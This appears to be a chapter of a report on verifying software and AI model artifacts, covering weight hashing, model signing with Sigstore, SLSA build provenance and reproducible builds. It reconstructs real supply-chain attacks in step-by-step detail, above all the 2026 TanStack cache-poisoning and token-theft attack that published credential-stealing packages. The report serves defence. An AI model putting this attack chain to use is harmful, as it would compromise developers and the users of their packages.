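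It also catches careless changes, such as an engineer's quick fix on one server that never reached the others. This works only if the stored value stays fixed. If the release software recomputes it for every new version, the hash will match even when that version contains a mistake made before release.

The check holds up better against a deliberate attacker when the code being measured cannot interfere with whatever measures it. Asokan and Paverd describe hybrid designs that achieve this on small devices with minor hardware changes. One of them, SMART, keeps the checking code in read-only memory, lets only that code use a secret key, and prevents other software from interrupting it. The verifier can recognise an answer made with the key, so it no longer needs to time the response, connect directly to the device or know exactly which processor it has. Larger machines can use protected hardware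 for the same purpose.

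## Checking a signature on weights, code or a vendor's statement

An operator who hashes weights as they load needs the developer's hash for comparison. A signature lets the developer distribute that hash through any website or mirror, because nobody can change it undetected. Software companies have signed their programs for decades, but models had no common signing format until 2025, when the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

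### One signature for a whole release

A model release is a folder of files. It usually holds several large files of weights, a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and some configuration files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers all of them with one signature. Signing and checking take five steps:

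1. The developer's software hashes every file in the release.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's name with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. The user's software checks the signature on the manifest.
5. It hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

The documentation for the signing software, which CERN hosts as *model-signing 1.1.1*, gives the last two steps in that order. Comparing the manifest with the files is useful only once the user knows who signed the manifest.

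Signing the whole folder matters because files other than the weights also affect a model's behaviour. If a developer signs only the weights, an attacker can still alter the templates and settings around them, as *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out.

### Short-lived certificates and a public log

OMS lets a developer sign with an ordinary private key, but the developer then has to protect that key for as long as anyone trusts it. A thief who copies the key can sign in the developer's name, and the developer may never find out. OMS also supports Sigstore, a signing service that removes the need for a long-lived key.

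Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works for a model. The developer, or the training software running under its own account, logs in through an identity provider, which issues a token stating who logged in. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a public key to that identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signing software then records the signature and the certificate in a public log, and the developer publishes proof of the log entry along with the model. Users can still check the signature after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

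Entries can only be added to the log. It is a Merkle tree, like the one Spoczynski and Melara use for weights, so changing an old entry would change the root hash, and outsiders can keep copies of earlier roots. To prove that an entry is in the log, the software supplies the hashes needed to compute the root from that entry, about 30 of them for a log with a billion entries.

None of this stops someone who takes over a developer's account from getting a genuine certificate and signing a tampered model with it. But doing so leaves an entry under the developer's name in the public log. If a company released three models last month and finds four entries, a thief or an employee has signed something without permission. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the project's listing on PyPI (the public index of Python packages), tells signers to watch the log for their own identity. If they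 don't, a false entry may go unnoticed, and even prompt discovery comes too late for anyone who has already run the model.

### Valid, but from whom?

Anyone who can log in to a supported identity provider can get a Sigstore certificate. An attacker can therefore tamper with a model and sign it under their own email address, and the signature will pass every cryptographic test. A user who checks that the signature is valid but not who signed it will accept the tampered copy.

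To avoid this mistake, the OMS command for checking a Sigstore signature takes the identity the user expects and the provider that should have confirmed it. IBM's *Signature verification* page, for example, gives granite.preview@ibm.com as the address users should check for on its Granite models. The provider matters too, since a careless one might let somebody register an IBM address they do not own.

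The same applies to code. ONNX, a project that maintains a file format for exchanging models, signs its Python packages and tells users to confirm that the publisher was the project's own repository. A stricter verifier can also require that the signature belong to one particular version of the source code, as Woodruff (2023) shows in introducing Sigstore's Python tools. An attacker who hijacks the project's release pipeline may still be able to sign under the right identity.

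The expected identity is a reference value, so users should also get it from somewhere other than the download page. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* has users fetch the company's public certificate from the same online catalogue as the model and its signature. Someone who saved the certificate months earlier has a better check than someone who downloads all three today. NVIDIA does recommend checking the hash of the verification tool, since a fake tool could approve anything.

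A signature may also come from the right signer but belong to the wrong model. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that if only the signer is checked, everything an approved signer has ever signed will pass. An attacker who controls the storage could swap in an older version with a known flaw, or a different model from the same company. Kliukovkin's remedy is to also check the model's name and, where possible, its version.

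### What happened before the signature

A signature can reveal only changes made to the files after the developer signs them. Google (2025) promises users a trustworthy model "[a]ssuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". That assumption can fail. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. An insider with that kind of access could alter a model before the company signs it, and the altered version would still pass the signature check.

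The changes a signature can reveal depend on when the model is signed. Sigstore recommends signing within the training process, so that any later change shows up. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, after training, optimising and packaging them. In a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, the site signs each model when its author uploads it. NVIDIA's and Kaggle's signatures would both be valid even if someone had changed the model between training and signing.

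A signature also doesn't show how the developer trained the model or on what data. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let developers add such details to the signed file, including the sources of the training data and the hardware used. Users could then verify that the developer made those statements, but would still need other evidence that the statements were true.

Developers and users also change models after release, and Spoczynski and Melara note that every change requires new hashes and a new signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines one such change, quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. The original developer's signature does not cover the changed copy, so users have to rely on whoever changed it.

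### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to offer signatures. One of the signed models is Meta's Llama 3.1, and users check its signature with NVIDIA's certificate. A valid signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but users have to take NVIDIA's word that the copy matches what Meta released.

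OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the Kaggle prototype. Authors upload models as usual, and Kaggle obtains a Sigstore certificate in the name of the author's Kaggle account, signs the model and displays its status. This removes a common reason for not signing, because authors don't have to learn anything new. But it also makes Kaggle a root of trust. Kaggle decides who may sign for an organisation, so an intruder in its account system could sign as any author, although the log would record each signature.

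The case study names NGC and Kaggle as hubs that have built in OMS. It does not name Hugging Face, the largest hub for open weights, although Sigstore mentions it as a site that could do so. Developers can still publish signature files there themselves, since the signature is separate from the model. IBM signs its open-weight Granite models but still calls signing an experimental feature. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026), developers on open hubs rarely sign a whole release. Someone who downloads weights from Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek should check whether the developer has signed them.

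### Checking the model when a server downloads it

A signature protects nobody unless someone checks it, and companies often start and stop copies of a model many times a day as demand changes. In July 2026, Kliukovkin studied signature checking in KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on clusters of servers. Before a copy of the model starts, a KServe component called the storage initializer usually downloads the weights from online storage. By default it doesn't verify them, so if an intruder has replaced the file, the server starts and answers requests with the intruder's weights.

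Kliukovkin found that publishers had begun to sign models but that enforcement on the download path was still manual. Many clusters have tools that check the signatures on ordinary programs before starting them, but those checks run before the storage initializer fetches the weights, so they don't cover the weights. An add-on from the Sigstore project can check model files once they are on disk, but only for workloads that an operator has marked. Red Hat's *Technology previews* lists model signing and verification among features the company has not yet fully released.

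Operators might object that checking such large files takes too long. Kliukovkin timed SHA-256 hashing on a cloud server with 32 GB of memory:

| Size of model | Download only | Hash during the download | Hash after the download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s (+7%) |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s (+53%) |

Hashing during the download added almost no time because the processor could hash each piece before the next one arrived. Hashing afterwards meant reading the file a second time. The 14 GB file fitted in memory, but the server had to read the 140 GB file from disk again, which added nearly 20 minutes.

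Gan and Ghodsi seem to disagree, since they treat the time spent hashing on the main processor as a serious problem. They report that GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash. At four bytes per parameter, that is roughly 250 MB per second. Kliukovkin's large download ran at only about 63 MB per second, slow enough that hashing during the download added no time. A server that loads weights from a fast local disk would have to wait for the hash. Kliukovkin's result therefore holds for slow downloads like the one measured, and it does not include the time needed to check the signature itself.

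Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe make this check itself, in the storage initializer. In strict mode, the server refuses to start if the check fails for any reason. A missing signature counts as a failure, because an attacker who could replace the weights could also delete the signature. However, strict mode also lets that attacker keep the model offline by damaging the files. A milder mode issues a warning and starts the model anyway. Kliukovkin regards this mode as a temporary aid for operators who are switching over, not as protection. The proposal was still under review at the time of the study.

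Even the strict mode checks the files only once, so another program with access to the same storage could still change them before the server loads them. If the model server crashes and restarts automatically, it reads the files again without a new check. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, narrows this gap by hashing the weights after they are loaded into the GPU's memory, up to 269 times faster than the CPU-based system they compared it with. Sentry assumes that whoever runs the check is honest, so it suits an operator worried about intruders but does little for a customer who doubts the operator.

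### When a company signs a statement about itself

Companies also sign statements about how they work, and the United States government tried to make its software suppliers do so. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* required federal agencies to use only software whose producers attested to secure development practices. A self-attestation was the minimum, but an agency could require an outside assessment if the software was critical enough.

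The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a common form in March 2024. As CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) set out, the chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attested that it consistently did four things:

- It developed and built the software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor login, logging and monitoring.
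- It made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy, using automated tools or something comparable.
- It kept records of where its own and third-party code came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
- It checked for vulnerabilities before each release, had a policy for fixing them, and accepted reports of flaws from outsiders.

The signer attested to all this "to the best of my knowledge". A company could instead submit a report from an approved outside assessor, and then nobody at the company had to sign. The requirement extended to cloud services, so it would have applied to a company selling an agency access to a language model. But the form did not cover which model was answering or how the developer had trained it.

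An agency could start using the software once it had received a properly signed form. It could ask for supporting evidence but did not have to. The GSA (2024), which buys goods and services for much of the government, began collecting forms for all affected software in June 2024. It accepted forms that vendors had already posted publicly or sent to CISA.

In January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14144 (Federal Register, 2025) tried to add a check on vendors' attestations. It stated that some suppliers committed to security practices but left well-known, exploitable flaws unfixed. The order called for vendors to submit evidence with their attestations. CISA would check every form for completeness and test a sample against the evidence. The government would publish the results with vendors' names, and the order encouraged officials to refer attestations that failed to the Attorney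 General.

President Trump deleted that part of the order in June 2025 through Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The attestation requirement remained in force until 23 January 2026, when the Office of Management and Budget withdrew it in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). The memorandum called the process "unproven and burdensome" and criticized it for not addressing insecure hardware. Each agency now sets its own requirements and may still use the form.

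### Did the form do any good?

Supporters and critics disagreed about how much work the form required. CISA estimated 3 hours and 20 minutes per form. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, for the industry group SAFECode, that members did not find the form especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would already meet its terms. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, that agencies sent follow-up questions, that vendors with many products faced a lot of paperwork, and that some agencies wanted attestations for products long past the end of support. Both accounts can be true, since CISA's estimate is for a single response and does not include a dispute with an agency about an old product.

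The more important disagreement was about liability. Wilfully false answers could break a federal criminal law. Nicholas Leiserson, who worked on the policy under Biden, said the form made it easier to bring a claim against a vendor that failed to meet its obligations. James Lewis, a former government official who opposed the repeal, argued that fear of such claims was the real burden for vendors. If he is right, that fear was also the main source of the form's value as evidence. To use invented percentages, if 95% of companies that follow the practices sign the form and 90% of the others do too, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and a signature is very weak evidence that a company follows the practices. If the threat of prosecution reduces the 90% to 40%, the ratio rises to about 2.4. The threat does not deter a chief executive who mistakenly believes that the company follows the practices.

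Liability also works slowly. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it sold federal agencies systems with security flaws from 2016 to 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. Bloomberg Government's *Illumina, DOJ Reach $9.8 Million False Claims Act Settlement* (2025) reported that Illumina was also accused of falsely stating that it followed cybersecurity standards. The case did not involve CISA's form. Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider* notes that a former employee brought the case. By the time of the settlement, the agencies had been using the machines for years, and an outsider might never have found out what the employee knew.

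A common form also saved work for agencies without their own security experts and gave vendors one set of requirements to meet. Even the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that welcomed the repeal, urged the White House to prevent a patchwork of rules. The 2026 memorandum suggests that agencies ask vendors for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and ask cloud providers for one that covers the live system. Such a list is still the vendor's own claim, but it is specific enough for an inspector to compare with the system.

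A customer negotiating with an AI company can ask for the same kind of precision. "We follow industry best practice" is hard to prove false, so the company risks little by signing it. It risks much more by signing a statement that it answered every request between two dates with weights that have a given hash, because evidence from a single server log or a former employee could disprove it.

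## Checking build records when the pipeline may be compromised

A signature cannot reveal changes that an attacker made before the owner signed. In 2020 SolarWinds, whose Orion software monitors computer networks, learned that it had been signing malware. According to SLSA, a specification for protecting software on its way from developer to user, attackers had compromised the company's build platform, the service that turns source code into a finished program. They installed an implant that added malicious code during each build. The source code in SolarWinds's repository looked normal, the company signed the updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

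In 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins had become slightly slow on a test machine and traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed to xz for about two years and become one of its maintainers. The release files that Jia Tan signed contained a build script that was missing from the public repository and that activated malicious code hidden in files that looked like test data. The signature was valid, so checking it would not have revealed the backdoor.

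Build provenance is meant to connect the file people install to the code they can read. It records which platform built the file, from what source and with what settings, and the platform usually signs the record.

### What the record contains

SLSA (pronounced "salsa") stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, and its current version is 1.2. Suppose that the company selling access to a named model publishes its safety-filter program and has a hosted service build it. In the format that SLSA recommends, the record would have these main fields:

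| Field | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The name and hash of each finished file | The filter program's SHA-256 hash |
| builder.id | The build platform, including the people who run it | The hosted build service |
| buildType | The kind of build, which determines how to read the other fields | "Run a release script from the repository" |
| externalParameters | The choices of whoever started the build | The company's repository, its main branch and the script's name |
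| internalParameters | Settings that the platform chose | The build machine's operating system |
| resolvedDependencies | What the build fetched, including the exact version of the source | The hash of one commit (a saved version of the code) and a list of libraries |
| metadata | Which run this was, and when | A run number and two times |

The external parameters need the most attention, because even an uncompromised platform will build whatever a user asks it to. An attacker can copy the company's repository, add malware, have the same service build the copy and receive an accurate record of the build. The record includes the name of the attacker's repository, but a customer will notice the switch only by comparing that name with the right one. Customers don't need to check the internal parameters, since they already trust the platform that set them.

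The record may be incomplete even when the platform has not been compromised. SLSA requires only a best effort at listing dependencies. The build steps, which the developer controls, may supply the finished file's hash. The record has no field for what a build takes from a cache of components left by earlier builds, so anyone who accepts the named builder is also trusting that its caches are clean.

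SLSA recommends checking a record in this order:

1. Check the signature and look up the builder in a list of trusted builders, which also sets the highest SLSA level at which the customer trusts each one.
2. Hash the file and compare the result with the record.
3. Compare the builder, repository, build type and external parameters with the expected values, and reject the file if the record contains a parameter that nobody expected.
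4. If practical, repeat the check for the dependencies.

The developer can publish the expected values through a protected channel, or the package's name can specify the repository, as in the Go programming language. A customer can also accept the first version on trust and investigate if a later record differs, but this works only if the first version was genuine. A package registry (the site that distributes packages) can check each file once for everybody when a developer uploads it. However, customers who check for themselves are also protected if someone breaks into the registry.

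### Build levels 0 to 3

The levels in SLSA's *Build* page describe how hard it is to falsify the record.

| Level | Requirement | Threat it answers | Whom the relying party still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Everyone who handled the file |
| 1 | A record exists, perhaps unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit | The developer, and anyone who could alter the file or the record |
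| 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build | The platform, and every developer who can influence the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build by insiders, other users of the platform or holders of stolen passwords | The platform's operators, and whoever controls the source code and build instructions |

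Forging a level 1 record is trivial. Forging a level 2 record takes a deliberate attack, which may still be easy, so this level mainly deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. At level 3, an attacker needs to exploit a vulnerability that most adversaries don't have the ability to exploit.

Each SLSA level applies to one build, not to the libraries that the build uses, so a level 3 program can contain a level 0 library. SLSA excludes dependencies because otherwise no developer could reach a level before all of their suppliers had.

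A build platform's SLSA level can also be a self-attestation. Operators can assess their own platforms or hire an auditor. Those who assess themselves should publish their evidence, but evidence submitted to an auditor can stay private. A customer who sees "level 3" should find out who made the assessment.

SLSA claims only that its higher levels would have made it harder for the SolarWinds attackers to forge provenance and remain inside the build system. Level 3 does not cover an attacker who controls the build platform and could sign a record that lists the right repository for an altered program. In the xz case, users could have insisted on release files that a hosted platform had built from the public repository. Jia Tan would then have had to add the missing script to the repository, where others might have noticed it. But maintainers are allowed to add files, and the disguised test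 data was already in the repository.

### Evidence about the source code

Version 1.2 added a source track, which covers how code gets into a repository. Level 1 requires a version control system. Level 2 requires a complete history that nobody can rewrite, and the service hosting the repository must issue a record of who made each change and when. At level 3, that service also continuously enforces the organisation's declared rules, such as requiring certain tests to pass. At level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, the line of development from which the project makes its releases.

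Level 4 would have made it harder for an xz maintainer to act alone, but the relying party would still have to trust the hosting service, its administrators and the judgement of the two people. A second reviewer might well have approved a compressed test file that nobody can read by eye. SLSA also accepts pseudonyms, so a project might not notice that one person controlled two accounts.

### How TanStack's own pipeline published malware

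TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. One of them has more than three million downloads a week, according to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026). The project builds its libraries with GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, and distributes them through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

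TanStack's release job obtained a short-lived identity token from GitHub, which npm accepted as proof that TanStack was publishing. The project therefore stored no npm password for its releases that a thief could steal and use for months. But developers quoted in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) pointed out that anyone who takes over the job can publish every package tied to that repository.

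On 11 May 2026 an attacker did so. TanStack's *Postmortem*, by Tanner Linsley, identifies three weaknesses and concludes that the attack needed all of them:

- An automatic job ran code from a stranger's proposed change inside the project's own trusted environment.
- That job shared a cache with the release job, so the stranger's code could leave altered files for the release job to load.
- Code running in the release job could read the identity token from the machine's memory.

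The attacker had copied TanStack's repository the day before, under a different name so that searches for copies would miss it. At about 10:49 UTC on 11 May they proposed a change that looked like a small simplification. GitHub usually waits for a maintainer's approval before it runs jobs on a newcomer's code, but TanStack had chosen a type of job that skips that step. By 11:29 the altered files were in the cache, but the malware never entered TanStack's main code. Two minutes later the attacker removed every change from the proposal, closed it and deleted the branch.

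Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated bug fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered cache, and the malware began to run. The malware broke the project's tests, so the job skipped its normal publishing step, but the malware took the identity token and published packages to npm directly. The first batch appeared at 19:20:39. Another routine change started a second release job, which loaded the same cache and led to a second batch at 19:26:14. In under six minutes, the attacker had published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages.

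Installing any of them ran a program that stole passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm. If the victim maintained other npm packages, the program republished those with the same malware inside.

TanStack had no alarm of its own and learned of the attack from outsiders. One researcher posted a detailed warning at about 19:50, and TanStack began marking the versions as unsafe at around 21:00. It could not withdraw most of them, because npm does not let developers remove a package that other packages depend on. TanStack had to ask npm's staff to remove them, and people could still install the malware in the meantime.

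### The spread to Mistral and others

By SLSA's count, the malware reached more than 170 packages, including some from the automation software company UiPath. SafeDep also lists the JavaScript library for OpenSearch, an open-source search engine.

The French AI company Mistral lost control of the libraries that developers use to call its models. Mistral (2026) reports nine malicious versions of three npm packages and one malicious version of its Python package. The npm and Python versions were each online for roughly three hours. The npm versions didn't work because they referred to a file that did not exist, but on Linux the Python version started stealing passwords and keys as soon as a program loaded it.

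Mistral found that the malware had affected a developer's device but not the company's wider infrastructure. Its advisory does not mention provenance. If the attacker uploaded the packages with that developer's stolen credentials, the packages would have lacked a record from Mistral's usual build platform, and a customer who required one could have rejected them, whereas TanStack's users had no missing record to warn them.

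### True statements and a false conclusion

The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance, which nobody could tell apart from the provenance of a genuine release. The malware had used the stolen token to get it signed through Sigstore, the signing service that npm relies on. SLSA's maintainers confirm that the main statements in it were accurate:

- The builder was a machine hosted by GitHub.
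- The repository was TanStack/router.
- The workflow (the file of instructions for the job) was TanStack's release workflow, running from the main branch.

The malware in TanStack's packages came from the cache, and the build record has no field for the cache. The malware published the packages itself after the official publishing step was skipped. A user reading the record would naturally, but wrongly, conclude that the release instructions had made the package from the code in TanStack's repository.

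The record's value as evidence therefore depends on the suspected attack. A thief who uploads a package from their own computer with a stolen npm password cannot produce a record naming TanStack's release workflow, so a valid record is strong evidence against that kind of theft, with a very high likelihood ratio. Someone who has hijacked the workflow gets the same record as an honest maintainer, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record doesn't help distinguish between them.

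The malicious packages also exploited trust in the repository's name. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) explains that each one contained an instruction for npm to fetch an extra component from an address within TanStack/router. The component was in the attacker's copy of the repository. GitHub serves commits from every copy of a repository under the original's address, so the attacker did not need write access to TanStack's repository.

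### Level 2, not level 3

The packages' provenance signatures were valid, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only SLSA build level 2, which does not require a platform to isolate builds from one another. SLSA's maintainers therefore reject several reports that the packages carried valid level 3 provenance, which would mean that SLSA's strictest build level had failed.

Level 3 specifically prohibits what happened at TanStack. One build must not be able to put false entries in a cache that another build uses, or to affect the environment of a later build. Build steps must not be able to reach the platform's signing secrets. The framework's maintainers say that the attack violated all three rules and that a platform that followed them would have blocked this route. The maintainers have an interest in defending their framework, but the specification's text supports them.

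The mistake is easy to make because GitHub can be the platform at either level. To reach level 3 on GitHub, developers currently have to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own. Their users then depend on whoever controls that workflow.

The maintainers also admit that, at every level, provenance can show which builder ran, from which source and with which parameters, but "does not tell you whether what ran was the code the producer intended". Once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no policy applied to the resulting record can repair the damage. Isolation blocks one route of attack, but an attacker who gets malicious code into the repository or a library will still receive an accurate level 3 record for the result.

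### What each remedy would have caught

An isolated builder would have kept the altered cache away from the release job. It would not have corrected TanStack's decision to run strangers' code in a trusted environment, and SLSA does not assess such decisions. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists the triggers behind this mistake as tied for the most frequent root cause, with five cases.

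GitHub has since made the mistake harder to exploit. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) changed its standard tool for fetching code so that it refuses the most common unsafe requests in this type of job. Developers can still fetch a stranger's code with other commands, and the change does not cover other types of job. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* reports that later that month GitHub also stopped jobs that outsiders can trigger from writing to the cache that releases use, which closes the route the attacker took. Even with both changes, malicious code that enters the release job another way, such as through a library, can still reach the identity token.

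A policy on expected builders would have let the packages through, since the builder, repository and workflow were all correct. Such a policy is still useful because it catches packages that someone built from an unofficial copy, uploaded by hand, or published under a confusingly similar name without access to the real repository. It would also catch a sudden change of build platform, which may be innocent but is worth asking about.

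Source attestations also would not have stopped the malicious packages if users had checked only the commit named in the provenance. That commit contained ordinary bug fixes that a maintainer had accepted. But the extra component from the attacker's copy had never been on a protected branch, so a user who required source attestations for every dependency would have found none for it. Few organisations can check every dependency themselves. SLSA lets a trusted verifier do this and publish a signed summary, but users then have to trust the verifier as well.

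Both release jobs failed, yet new packages appeared while they were running, which should never happen in a normal release. An alert for that combination would have been faster than any of the people involved, but SLSA's maintainers note that the usual checking tools ignore whether a job succeeded. The first job failed at 19:20:47, eight seconds after its packages reached npm. An alert at that moment would have come more than five minutes before the second batch and about half an hour before the researcher's warning. It could not have recalled the first batch, and it would have worked only because the malware happened to break the tests. TanStack considers that luck and believes a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

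In its postmortem, TanStack also regrets that nobody had to approve individual publications. Once npm trusted the release workflow, any code running in it could publish. Linsley suggests either going back to short-lived npm tokens with a manual review, or detecting publications that come from an unexpected step of the workflow. A manual review would slow down every legitimate release, but it would probably have stopped this attack, because no maintainer was trying to publish 42 packages twice in six minutes.

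For users, a copy of the package from an independent rebuilder would have been safe, since the rebuilder would not have used TanStack's cache.

TanStack chose simpler measures. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, it removed the risky type of job, turned off its caches and pinned every outside component in its workflows to an exact version. It also admitted it had been careless, because GitHub had warned about this type of job for years.

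### The Red Hat packages

Three weeks later, attackers used a related malware kit against Red Hat, which makes Linux software for businesses. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a malicious extension for VS Code, a popular code editor. The extension compromised a GitHub account, which the attackers used on 29 May to add malicious code to Red Hat's repositories. Red Hat identified 32 affected npm packages, all components of the website where customers manage its cloud services. It found that no released product contained them and closed the incident on 17 June.

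The bulletin does not mention provenance. The security company Corgea reports that the attacker added new release workflows to the repositories, requested identity tokens from GitHub and published the packages with provenance that looked normal. The security company Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave*, says the malicious commits had no connection to the repositories' existing history and bypassed code review.

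If those accounts are right, the remedies would have performed very differently than at TanStack. Isolating builds from each other would have helped little, because the attacker had an account that could write the build instructions. Source attestations would have helped much more, because a commit that skipped review could not have satisfied a policy requiring two reviewers. A policy on expected builders would have accepted the packages if it named only GitHub and the repository. It might have rejected them if it also named the main branch and the attacker's workflow ran from somewhere else.

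Red Hat based its finding about its products on its own build and dependency records, so its customers are relying on another self-attestation. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software and suffered a ransom incident through the TanStack malware, also sought an outside check. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders got no further than the company's GitHub environment, and that the company hired the security firm Mandiant to audit the incident independently. Mandiant worked from Grafana's logs, so the value of its audit depends partly on whether the intruders could have altered them.

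## Rebuilding the artifact to check it independently

For some claims, a relying party can repeat the work and compare results without a company's logs. A puzzle that researchers solved in October 2026 shows how much more reliable this can be than the memory of the people involved.

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves that many digital signatures now rely on. Each curve came with a seed, a 160-bit number from which anyone could compute part of the curve's definition. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to produce weak curves. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best-known story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas later tried to reconstruct the seeds but had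 forgotten the sentence (Schneier, *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*, 2023). Solinas died in 2023, and the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda later offered a reward for the missing sentences in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*.

There were no such sentences. Anthropic announced that an internal version of Claude had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The employee who gave Claude the problem had not mentioned the joke (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*). Valsorda then wrote his own version of the procedure and confirmed the result (Valsorda, 2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*). For the curve P-256, the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed is the second valid one it produces.

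Anyone can check this without trusting Anthropic or Valsorda by running the procedure, since a wrong procedure would have practically no chance of producing even one of the seeds. The result also limits the NSA's choice of seeds. Valsorda assumes that it could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 valid candidates, which gives about 63 million × 16, or roughly 2^30, choices. The attack that critics had described assumed about 2^70. It is still unexplained why the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published.

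### Building the same program twice

A reproducible build produces identical bytes whenever anyone repeats it from the same inputs. Suppose the company from the earlier examples publishes the source code of its safety filter and the finished program. If an outsider builds the source code and gets a file with the same hash as the published program, nobody can have added anything to the program during the company's build. The outsider can check this without the company's build service, cache or signing keys.

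Two untampered builds of the same source code often differ for trivial reasons, usually embedded dates, the name of the build folder, the order in which the computer listed the files, or language settings. If a compiler writes the current time into each program, builds made a second apart will have different hashes. Developers can remove such details, or record them so that others can recreate the same conditions. Debian, a free operating system, records the build environment of each package in a "buildinfo" file. If the results still differ, the tool diffoscope shows where.

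An independent rebuilder does this work for everyone else. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that promotes the practice, runs a program called rebuilderd that monitors Debian's official packages and tries to reproduce them. An older Debian stress test builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. Gevers (2026), a member of Debian's release team, points out that users need the rebuilder's result more because it concerns the files they install.

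In May 2026 Debian made reproducibility a requirement. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that its software now keeps new packages out of "testing", the branch that becomes the next release, if the rebuilder cannot reproduce them. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. The block began on 9 May, according to Rudra (2026). Maintainers can ask for exceptions. *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) reports that 98.29% of the packages that run on any type of processor were reproducible at that time and 414 were not.

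Other collections are further behind. Up to 93% of packages in the Nix collection were reproducible in 2024, according to a study summarised in the June report from Reproducible Builds (2026). In IzzyOnDroid, a catalogue of Android apps, two thirds of the apps were reproducible by June 2026. PyPI distributes much of the software used to build and run AI models, but Cannon (2026) notes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python still lacks a defined way to do reproducible builds.

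A high reproduction rate makes each failure more informative. If 7% of untampered packages fail to reproduce and tampered ones always fail, a mismatch is about 14 times as likely for a tampered package as for an untampered one. If only 1.71% of untampered packages fail, it is about 58 times as likely. Tampering is so rare that nearly all mismatches still have innocent causes, but a package that matched last month and no longer does is worth investigating.

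### Who rebuilds, and what a match shows

A user who relies on a single rebuilder has only moved their trust from one organisation to another. Reproducible Builds describes a demonstration in which a Debian computer requests a signed statement from two independent rebuilders before it installs a package. The user can set how many rebuilders must agree. If a user requires two out of three, an attacker has to corrupt the original build and two rebuilders, and one broken rebuilder can't block every update. The rebuilders should also differ from one another. For example, DevGuard, a security software project, builds its releases both on GitHub's machines and on a German government platform, and compares the hashes.

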